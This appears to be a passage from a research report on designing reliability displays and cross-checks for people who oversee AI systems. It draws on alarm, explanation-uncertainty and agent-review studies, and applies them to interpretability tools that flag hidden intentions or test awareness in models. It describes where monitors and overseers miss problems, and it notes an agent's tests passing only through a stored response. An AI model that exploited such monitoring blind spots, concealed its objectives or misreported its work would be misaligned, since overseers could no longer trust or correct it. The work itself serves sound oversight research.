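To choose thresholds, a designer needs to know how people respond to an alarm with a given predictive value. One common pattern is probability matching, in which someone who knows that an alarm is right 30 per cent of the time acts on about 30 per cent of its alerts. Another is all-or-nothing responding, in which a person acts on nearly every alert or ignores nearly every one.

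Matching feels like a sensible compromise, but it wastes effort when people cannot tell which alerts are true. If an alarm is right with probability *p*, a person who acts on a share *q* of its alerts makes the right decision this often:

*q* · *p* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 30 per cent, matching gives 0.09 + 0.49, or 58 per cent correct decisions. Ignoring every alert gives 70 per cent.

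In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) measured how many people use each strategy. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in the same kind of simulated plant with a binary alarm, which was right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time depending on the group. Thirty-five of the students either acted on at least 90 per cent of alarms or ignored at least 90 per cent, even though the group averages looked like matching, at least in the groups whose alarm was right up to 50 per cent of the time.

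The students' responses depended on the alarms' predictive value. In the groups at 70 and 90 per cent, 16 of 21 students acted on almost every alarm. In the three groups at 50 per cent or below, 16 of 35 ignored almost every alarm, another 16 acted on some, and 3 acted on almost all. Those who acted on some usually acted on a higher percentage of alarms than the predictive value. At 50 per cent, for example, they acted on 66 per cent. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students hesitated to ignore a possible fault altogether. People ignored far fewer alarms in later experiments where they could check them against other data.

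An average response rate can therefore mislead whoever runs a team of overseers. If the team investigates 30 per cent of low-grade flags, every overseer may be investigating some of them, or three in ten may be investigating all of theirs and the others none. In the second case, whether the team finds a real problem depends on who is on duty.

People also made the most wrong decisions when the predictive value was around 50 per cent, meaning that about half the alarms were true. This is unavoidable when nobody can tell true alarms from false ones. A single alarm with a predictive value near 50 per cent is the best candidate for splitting into grades, provided the tool's score can separate alerts that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely.

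How the display expresses the grade seems to matter less. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, asked people to judge whether images of random dots were mostly blue or orange, using an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a phrase, or a phrase with a graphic. People performed about equally well with every format, but much worse than they would have if they had combined the aid's judgement with their own optimally.

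### Effects on other work

Studies of alarms differ on whether more grades free overseers for other tasks. Wiczorek and colleagues found no difference in the ordering task between binary, three-stage and four-stage alarms. But they report that in an earlier experiment in the same simulated plant, people completed more orders with a three-stage alarm than with a binary one.

Their explanation is that the grades saved people a good deal of work in the earlier experiment, where people acted on about 70 per cent of the binary alarms but only 47 per cent of all alerts from the three-stage system. In the later experiment, people already ignored almost half of the binary alarms, so they had less work left to save. Manzey and colleagues also linked ignoring alarms to getting more done, since students whose alarms were usually false ignored more of them and completed more orders. Time saved on alerts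 is a benefit only if the ignored alerts were not worth acting on, and the pilots saved no time at all.

### Two grades for 55 flags

The tool in the earlier example examines 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a hidden intention. It raises 55 flags, and 16 are correct. If a second threshold puts 10 flags in a high grade and 45 in a low grade, with 8 correct flags in each, the high grade has a predictive value of 80 per cent and the low grade 18 per cent.

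If overseers behave like the students, they will investigate all 10 high-grade flags and hardly any of the others. The table compares the consequences of this with those of investigating everything and of probability matching.

| Policy | Flags investigated | Real problems found, of 20 | Investigations that find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate every flag | 55 | 16 | 39 |
| Investigate the high grade only | 10 | 8 | 2 |
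| Match each grade's predictive value | 16 | about 8 | about 8 |

Ignoring the low grade avoids 45 investigations but halves the hit rate, from 80 to 40 per cent. Matching is the worst choice here, because it takes 16 investigations to find about as many problems as the high grade yields in 10.

The low grade also shows why people should not judge a grade by its predictive value alone. Low-grade flags are right 18 per cent of the time, the same as yellow alerts in the four-stage system. In the plant, 30 per cent of containers were faulty, so a container with a yellow alert was less likely than average to have a fault. Only 2 per cent of the transcripts are bad, so one with a low-grade flag is about nine times as likely as average to contain a hidden intention. The student who ignored yellow alerts was right to do so, but an overseer who ignored low-grade flags would discard half of the problems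 the tool had found.

Whether the low grade deserves investigation depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real problem and *F* the cost of an investigation that finds nothing. If an investigation reliably finds any real problem and prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, as in the chemical plant, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent to justify an investigation. If missing a hidden intention is 20 times as bad as a wasted investigation, *p* only has to exceed about 5 per cent, and the low grade is well above that. The low grade would not be worth investigating only if a miss were less than about 4.6 times as bad as a wasted investigation.

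The same rule suggests that a threshold, like a figure for a single case, is most useful where it changes what the overseer should do. An overseer who can accept, investigate or stop needs at most two thresholds, which give three grades, including silence. The students could only repair a container or leave it, and when given four grades they mostly settled on two responses.

Developers also have to estimate each grade's predictive value from past cases, and each extra grade leaves fewer cases for each estimate. If 8 of 10 high-grade flags were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. If 8 of 45 lower-grade flags were right, the range is about 9 to 31 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so two grades are defensible on this evidence. If the developer split the 10 high-grade flags again, the ranges for the two halves would almost certainly overlap, and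 the display would show a distinction that the data didn't support.

A low grade will stay in use only if somebody is responsible for checking the flags that receive it. Overseers could investigate a fixed number of randomly chosen low-grade flags each day, instead of deciding case by case whether to check each one. This would still miss problems, but it would keep the number of checks from dwindling to zero and give the developer a running estimate of the grade's predictive value.

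### Where explanations differ from alarms

All of these experiments used alarms, each of which makes a single claim, such as that a container is too heavy. Students heard a sound after each mistake in practice and had exact predictive values before the main test. Their responses matched the grades closely, but this depended on that training. An overseer may eventually learn whether a transcript was bad, but will rarely learn whether a sentence about the model's internal processing was true. Without such feedback, overseers cannot learn from experience how reliable a grade is or notice when it goes out of date.

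An explanation also makes several claims. An NLA, for example, writes four or five snippets for one activation. If each of five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true and their errors were independent, all five would be true only 33 per cent of the time. With a single grade on the whole text, the overseer would have to guess which claim it applied to.

A grade also requires a single scale from worse to better, and explanations don't have one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* scores NLA explanations separately on how much information a reader can recover from them, how well the context supports their claims, and how well written they are. With the usual training, the first score rose while the other two got worse. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the explanation to fit a range of possible activations instead of one, and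 it kept the gain in information while slowing the growth in unsupported claims. So a change in training can alter how usefulness relates to truth, and a developer would have to measure the grades again for each version of the tool.

The type of claim also matters. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, longer training hurt an NLA's performance on some auditing tasks but not others, so a "high" grade on one task would be a poor guide to its performance on the others.

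Wording is perhaps the most serious difference. In the chemical plant, the message beside each alert was "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high", so the words always matched the grade. An NLA's wording has no such connection to its reliability. An overseer could see a low-grade mark next to "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" and remember the sentence better than the mark. Park and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning, which is a reason to expect this problem. The alarm experiments cannot show whether the mark or the sentence would influence an overseer more, because the wording of their alerts never conflicted with the grade.

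The alarm results carry over best when a developer reduces many explanations to one yes-or-no claim. Anthropic's measure of whether a model suspects a test already does this. One explanation out of fifty is enough to count, so the measure is a binary alarm with the lowest possible threshold. A developer could add a higher threshold, such as ten explanations out of fifty, and show the overseer a grade instead of the sentence. In Anthropic's tests on documents, recurring claims were true more often than isolated ones, which gives some reason to hope that a higher count would mean a higher predictive value. Nobody has measured that predictive value for claims about what a model believes.

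Such grades would still depend on how well the tool separates real cases from harmless ones. When Donnelly and colleagues tested tools on a model with a known sign of test awareness, the best median AUROC was 0.72. If the scores followed the usual bell curves, this would mean a *d′* of about 0.8, less than half that of the chemical plant's alarm. Suppose that 2 per cent of transcripts are real cases and that the top grade's threshold admits only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. At a *d′* of 1.7, the top grade would catch about 27 per cent of the real cases, and about 35 per cent of the transcripts in that grade would be real cases. At a *d′* of 0.8, those figures would fall to about 7 and 12 per cent.

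## Showing, softening or withholding doubtful explanations

When a claim has a poor reliability estimate, the designer can show it marked as doubtful, soften it by making it less prominent, or leave it out. Showing every claim keeps all the information, but the display takes longer to read and overseers may ignore the marks. Softening directs attention to the stronger claims, but the result may no longer match what the tool reported. Withholding saves the most time, but it discards any doubtful claims that were true and makes the tool look more reliable than it is.

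### An experiment with noisy measurements

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compared showing feature attributions, which divide a model's output among its inputs, with softening them. Their model predicted a wine's quality from five chemical measurements, and a bar for each measurement indicated how much it had raised or lowered the score. Some measurements were noisy, and an error in the alcohol reading would change the length of the alcohol bar.

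The researchers showed this uncertainty by drawing many possible readings at random from the range of measurement error, calculating the bar for each and plotting the spread. Their first design was a violin plot, which is widest where values are most likely. Many people in an online pilot had trouble learning to read it, so the main experiment used a ± number for each bar instead.

To suppress the uncertainty, they changed the explanation itself. It comes from a simple linear model *g*, fitted to the wine model *f* on cases similar to the one in question. The fitting normally minimises the gap between the two, and suppression adds a penalty for relying on noisy inputs:

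Σ *c*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² + λ · Σ (σᵢ · *w*ᵢ)²

*c*(*x*) gives more weight to closer cases, *w*ᵢ is the weight of input *i* in the explanation, σᵢ is the uncertainty of its reading, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Noisy inputs get smaller weights, and the other inputs compensate because *g* still has to match *f*. In one case, alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's shrank from −1.2 to −0.5, while sulphur dioxide's rose from +0.9 to +1.4.

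The main experiment's analysis included 131 people recruited online. The system had five versions, four with explanations and one without, and each person judged 15 wines with each of two versions. They estimated a score from 0 to 100 for each wine and accepted it if the score was above 50. In the suppressed versions, they could see the original bars by hovering over the chart. The table compares the four versions with explanations. "Similar" means the result did not differ clearly from the plain bars by the researchers' strict standard of p < 0.001. The ratings run from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with 1 for "slightly agree" and 2 for "agree".

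| | Plain bars | Uncertainty shown | Uncertainty suppressed | Suppressed, with the rest shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 s | 18.3 s | similar | similar |
| Right decisions, of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (similar) | 13.9 | 13.6 (similar) |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | similar | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | similar | 1.74 | similar |

Wang and colleagues also measured decision quality as the distance between a participant's score and the true score. Participants who saw either suppressed version scored almost a point closer to the true score than those who saw the version that showed uncertainty, but no version was clearly better than the plain bars.

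The experiment cannot show whether the explanations informed people or only persuaded them, even though its results seem to favour suppression. Every prediction was on the correct side of 50, so a participant who always followed the system would have made 15 correct decisions out of 15, and anything that made people follow it more closely would have improved their results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect suppressed explanations to also lead people to trust wrong predictions.

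Suppression reduced the displayed uncertainty, but the alcohol reading was as noisy as before and the wine model still depended on it. One of 12 interviewees became more confident because the displayed uncertainty had gone down. Wang and colleagues warn that users could wrongly conclude that a suppressed input hardly affects the model. They recommend using the original explanation as the main one and the suppressed version as a supplement.

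Showing uncertainty had another problem besides the three extra seconds. One interviewee thought a low vinegar reading should raise a wine's score, but the system gave the reading −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She used the uncertainty to justify adding a point to her own estimate. An overseer who already believes a model is safe could similarly use high uncertainty to justify that belief.

### Doubt about the explanation itself

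The uncertainty in the wine experiment came from noisy inputs rather than an unfaithful tool. An NLA can write a false sentence about an activation even though it receives an exact copy, so there is no measurement error to show as a ± number.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to this problem by modelling the uncertainty of the explanation method. The methods it studies make many slightly altered copies of an input, record how the output responds and fit a linear model to the results. Two runs on the same case can give different explanations. The paper's version adds a range to each feature's importance. In one example with 100 altered inputs, the ranges overlapped too much to tell which feature mattered most. With 2,000, the ranges were narrow and one feature was clearly the most important.

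Using more altered inputs shrinks these ranges towards zero, but it does not remove the mismatch between a linear explanation and a nonlinear model. Slack and colleagues estimate that mismatch separately. A display with only these ranges could show a very precise figure for an explanation that describes the model badly.

### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

An explanation with several claims could have one mark for the whole text or a mark for each part. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared the two with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI model that got four of them wrong. They could follow links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

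Everyone saw the same answer text. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and another saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain.

| Where uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
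|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67% | 56% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | similar | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | similar | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI more often. Marking each step made them check less: web searches fell from 34 to 25 per cent of questions, and people clicked fewer links. But it also made them less confident in their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the detailed display as a substitute for checking. One participant in that group did not verify anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

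The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The percentages for answers and steps came from the AI's stated confidence, whereas the shading came from word probabilities, and the diagram looked very different from the other displays. The researchers also chose not to correct the estimates for overconfidence. Better estimates or a plainer display of the steps could have changed the results.

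Even so, the drop in checking suggests that marking each claim in an NLA explanation, the closest equivalent to marking each step, could also make people check less. Shading individual words is harder to defend. A word's probability depends partly on how many other words would have fitted, so a true claim can contain an improbable word and a false one can consist entirely of probable words. Some participants used the shading to find what to verify, while others called it "visual noise".

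### Hedged wording

A designer could also put the doubt into the sentence, for example by adding "possibly". Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges on 210 people using recordings of a puzzle. In the recordings, a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model chose one, correctly only 36 per cent of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each choice, usually without seeing the board.

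| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place the hedges in the third row, and put them on about half of the wrong moves. These hedges helped people reject wrong moves and had little effect when the move was right. No real system could place hedges this way, because it would need to know which moves were wrong.

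The hedges in the fourth row were based only on the AI's stated uncertainty about which piece to choose. Of the hedged moves, 69 per cent were wrong, which is little better than random placement because about 64 per cent of all moves were wrong. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell for both right and wrong moves, and fell more for right ones, though neither drop was statistically reliable. People accepted right moves with a hedge 49 per cent of the time, down from 87 per cent without it. They accepted wrong moves without a hedge 62 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent with the description alone. That rise may be chance, but people could plausibly read a missing hedge as a sign of confidence when other messages have one.

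Poelitz and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people accepted answers less often when they began with phrases like "I'm not sure", but accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues describe the same experiment more favourably, saying the phrases reduced reliance on wrong answers. The puzzle study shows more clearly that hedges help when they fall mostly on wrong claims. Nobody can yet estimate which claims in NLA explanations of a model's thinking are wrong well enough to place hedges that way.

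The precise description helped even without an uncertainty estimate, because people could compare it with the instruction and notice a mismatch. This is a reason to keep doubtful interpretability outputs specific. If a designer replaced "the shutdown is at noon on Friday" with "the shutdown may be soon", the overseer would lose the detail needed to spot the error.

Hedges inside the text also cause a problem specific to NLAs, because the verbalizer sometimes writes its own hedges and an overseer could not tell them from those the display added based on a test. A mark outside the sentence avoids this confusion.

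### Words, numbers, labels and graphics

There is little evidence that one format is best. Neither Bartlett and McCarley nor Ingram and colleagues found that any format they compared was clearly best.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to assess systems that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy percentages. The other also saw a coloured map of where a system was certain or uncertain, with example images. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanation or their trust in it. Newen and colleagues call a difference in mistrust significant, but its p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The map contained more information than the percentages, so even a clear difference would not have shown that graphics are better than numbers. Some participants found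 the map's background colours confusing, as others had found the violin plots in the wine pilot.

Since the format seems to matter little, a designer can choose one that the estimate supports. A count such as "about 60 in 100 claims like this are right" works if someone has tested similar claims under similar conditions. If tests show only that some kinds of claim are right more often than others, an ordered label such as "stronger" or "weaker" reflects the results more accurately than a percentage. Designers need to test graphics with the people who will use them.

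### What a filter removes

Removing an oracle's low-agreement answers, as Bauer and colleagues do, can raise the accuracy of the remaining answers. In an invented example, an oracle gives 100 answers, 10 of which are warnings about a hidden objective, and a filter keeps the 30 with the highest agreement.

| | Right before the filter | Right after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 36 of 90 | 23 of 28 |
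| Warnings | 4 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| All answers | 40 of 100 | 24 of 30 |

An overseer who sees only the filtered answers would find the oracle right 80 per cent of the time, but across all its answers it is right 40 per cent of the time. Even after filtering, its warnings are right no more than half the time. The filter also removes 16 right answers, including three of the four true warnings.

In practice, the filter could remove more warnings than this. If true warnings get low agreement because hidden objectives are hard for an oracle to recover, the filter will remove them more often than it removes trivial facts. It will also pass answers that an oracle repeats by default.

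Applying the same cut-off to every claim also disregards what the claim is about. Under the rule for investigating flags, a warning can be worth following up even when it is probably false. A filter that requires at least a 50 per cent chance that a claim is true would remove many such warnings. It would be safer to filter routine details strictly but let nearly all warnings through. The display should also show how many answers the filter removed and let overseers read them, and anyone publishing an accuracy figure should also give the figure before filtering.

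*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) proposes a filter that runs before an explanation is generated. It measures how much several versions of a model disagree about a case and postpones the explanation if the disagreement is high. Across four datasets and five types of model, explanations of high-disagreement cases were less faithful and varied more after small changes to the input. The filter saves computing time and avoids some misleading explanations.

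Withholding explanations when disagreement is high can leave overseers without them on unusual cases, where disagreement is likely to be highest and an overseer may most want an explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues also describe using disagreement to pick out uncertain cases for a slower, more thorough explanation method. That seems better than withholding the explanation when a transcript might contain serious misbehaviour.

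### Showing explanations to some people at some times

The decision to withhold can also depend on the reader. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients, with advice from a simulated AI system. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the system's advice and its confidence. Some never saw an explanation, some always did, and some saw one only when their last trust rating was below 5.

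Trust strongly affected what people did with the advice. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When trust was low, explanations that supported the advice made people reject correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often than no explanation did, and made their decisions 10 to 19 per cent more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors less accurate.

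When people's trust was above 8, the researchers did the opposite and gave them reasons why the advice might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 per cent and again improved accuracy. Participants made better decisions overall, so the explanations did more than raise or lower their reliance on the system.

This would be hard to copy in an interpretability display. Srinivasan and Thomason had participants report their trust after every problem, and could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour. Participants' trust also changed in response to seeing the right answers, which overseers rarely get for claims about a model's processing. A simpler version would hide the explanation until the overseer has made a first judgement from the transcript, but the study did not test that separately from the effects of trust.

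### Four claims, three treatments

Suppose an NLA explanation of the Kyle transcript contains four claims. The first three and all the figures are invented for this example, and the fourth paraphrases the sentence Anthropic reported. The filter in the last column removes any claim with an estimate below 50 in 100.

| Claim | Right in tests of similar claims | Show with a mark | Soften | Withhold |
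|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about shutting down an AI system. | 90 in 100 | "About 90 in 100 are right" | At the top | Shown |
| An engineer is having an affair. | 60 in 100 | "About 60 in 100 are right" | Below the first claim | Shown |
| The shutdown is at "noon on Friday". | 15 in 100 | "About 15 in 100 are right" | Folded away under "weak details" | Removed, with a note that one claim is missing |
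| The model thinks the scenario was constructed to manipulate it. | Never tested | "Not measured" | On a separate line, at full size, marked "not measured" | On a separate line, marked "not measured" |

When every claim is marked, the overseer can compare the first three with the transcript and find that the transcript gives no time for the shutdown. This takes the longest, and the figures are most precise for claims the overseer can settle by reading the transcript, where they are least useful.

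Softening saves some of that time. The weak details, most of them false, stay available in a folded section, but few overseers will open it, so the 15 in 100 that are true will mostly go unread. As in the wine experiment, readers' attention may shift to whatever remains prominent, even though the claims, unlike the bars in that experiment, do not have to add up to a total.

Withholding the false detail raises the average estimate for the tested claims from 55 to 75 in 100, although the NLA has not improved. It also removes the only visible error, the invented time. An overseer who noticed that error might have become more sceptical of the claim about the model's thinking, which now appears beside two obviously true statements. It is unclear whether that scepticism would be right, because in the couplet example the NLA invented a quotation but its claim about the planned rhyme was fairly well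 supported.

The fourth claim is the one that matters to the overseer, but it has no estimate. If the software treats the missing estimate as zero, the filter deletes the claim. If it leaves the space blank, the claim looks like one that nobody has reason to doubt. A grey "low" label would also be wrong, because it means that somebody tested similar claims and found most of them false. A claim marked "not measured" has no such evidence against it, and claims of this kind could be right 10 times in 100 or 90 times in 100.

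The two marks also call for different actions. An overseer can reasonably skip a routine detail with a low estimate, but an unmeasured claim that the model suspects it is being tested needs other evidence, such as a rerun of the scenario with its artificial features removed. "Not measured" should therefore have its own wording and shape, rather than being the lowest step on the colour scale used for estimates. It should also come with a short reason, such as "no test has checked claims about what the model believes".

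None of these experiments included a mark for unmeasured reliability, so nobody knows how overseers would respond to one. In the wine experiment, when the display showed uncertainty, people who disliked uncertainty stayed further from the system's score than people who tolerated it. Even with a separate mark, some overseers might similarly treat "not measured" as "probably false" and dismiss a true warning.

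## Giving overseers ways to check within their workload

A reliability display can show an overseer which outputs to doubt, but the overseer then needs evidence to check them against and time to do so. A cross-check compares an output with independent evidence before the overseer acts on the output.

### Alarms that people can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 students in their simulated chemical plant. The alarm caught 80 per cent of faulty containers but sounded for 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across groups. In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm, and many ignored nearly every one. In the other three, they could open raw data that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

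The table shows what students mostly did when an alarm sounded.

| Experiment | People | Alarm right 10% of the time | Right 30 or 50% | Right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raw data | 56 | Ignored it | Varied between people | Acted on it |
| Raw data, about 8 seconds a check | 80 | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Raw data, about 14 seconds a check | 60 | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Raw data and an extra task | 60 | Ignored it | Checked | Acted on it |

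When raw data first became available, none of the students whose alarms were right 10 or 30 per cent of the time ignored nearly all the alarms. They made the right decision on 98 and 95 per cent of alarms respectively. The group whose alarms were right 70 per cent of the time made the right decision on only 82 per cent, because its members more often acted without checking. The students with the least reliable alarms therefore made the best decisions, but they did less of their other task, ordering chemicals. Those whose alarms were right half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the experiment without raw data.

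People were more willing to risk a needless repair than a miss, even though either error lost them two points. When 90 per cent of alarms were correct, they acted on most of them without checking and accepted a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. When only 10 per cent were correct, ignoring an alarm carried the same chance of being wrong, but they checked almost every time. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". It may be less wasteful for overseers of AI systems, if missing a real problem does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

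Making the check harder had little effect. When students had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, they checked slightly less often, but only 3 of 60 ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. In the last experiment, students also had to replace the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order, which took at least 40 seconds each time. In the group at 10 per cent, students went back to ignoring most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90 per cent.

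The extra task also reduced checks of silent cases. When silence was right 93 per cent of the time, students checked about 40 per cent of silent cases without the extra task and about 9 per cent with it. Busy overseers might similarly stop looking at unflagged transcripts well before they stop looking at flagged ones.

The tool in the transcript example has a predictive value of 29 per cent, close to the value for the group that kept checking even with the extra task. That is encouraging, but the students' checks took seconds and always gave a definite answer. Investigating a transcript could take much longer and still be inconclusive. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people bother with it.

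### Reading the record of an agent's work

For an AI agent, the raw data is often a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run at Microsoft, of how well people use such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

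In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve results were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them got to the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements, along with the assumptions the agent had made. People caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. They spent almost nine minutes per answer with the checklist and six and a half with the others. Each summary came with its own tasks, which may account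 for some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged half their answers with this version and half with the original record.

| | Original record | With linked checklist |
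|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, even the time saving could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported and has a plausible cause. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence.

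Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. An overseer could do the same with an NLA explanation by confirming its claims about the transcript and then accepting its claims about the model's thinking.

### Checks that could not have found the problem

People can work hard at checking and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

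Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply trusted the agent, because in 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required. The researchers traced how the 43 failures came about:

- In 6 cases, people relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, they checked in a generic way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
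- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect.
- In 5, their test exposed the defect, but they misread the result.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

One program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. The hard part is thinking of a test that would give a different result if the code were wrong.

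Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't conclude from these figures that longer checks would have caught more defects. Better-aimed checks probably would have. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks could expose the defect, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

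An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from six people.

Experienced developers take similar shortcuts in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran and found a full review afterwards too much work. Some treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the agent's summary. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as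 necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. Overseers of a busy system will take shortcuts too, so a designer should try to provide ones that can reveal a problem.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

One option is to give overseers the evidence and leave out the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people fact-checking AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its label, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

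This suggests that an interpretability display should show the relevant transcript passages first and the tool's conclusion later, or only on request. The comparison is inexact, though, because a transcript can't establish what a model was thinking in the way that a search result can establish whether a claim about the world is true.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. The gain may be small in other settings. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a simple combination was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of items in that test, which left little to gain. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the benefit depends on people and AI making different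 errors and on having a way to exploit the difference. An overseer who sees only what the tool saw is unlikely to make different errors.

Somebody also has to find the evidence to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that sorts an agent's code or activity record into small units of behaviour. In an activity record, each unit joins a demand, an action and a response. The method keeps the source location of every piece of evidence and links related units by fixed rules, without a language model. An AI monitor then reads the sorted evidence and lists the decisions a user should verify.

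In one test, the researchers made five changes to each of 100 software projects, all of which altered what the program did without failing its existing tests. For example, a program that should have marked only exact answers as correct might now accept answers with a similar meaning. All eight AI models located the changed code better with the sorted evidence than with the original files, by 5 to 23 points out of 100. But their scores for understanding what had changed rose by less than 5 points, and one model's score didn't rise at all. Evidently, a monitor can find the right evidence and still misinterpret it, as did the people who misread their own test results.

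Sun and colleagues did not measure whether people oversee agents better with this method, but they describe five cases of its use. In one, an agent's tests of a connection to an outside service passed only because the software reused a stored response. The monitor found no live request in the records and reported that the connection was still unverified.

### What counts as an independent check

With the stored response, the tests would have passed whether or not the service was working, so they weren't an independent check. A useful check on a claim from an interpretability tool must be able to give a different result if the claim is false, and it must not depend on that tool.

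Reading the transcript meets both conditions for claims about the text. It is little help in checking claims about the model's processing, because the transcript would usually look the same whether those claims were true or false.

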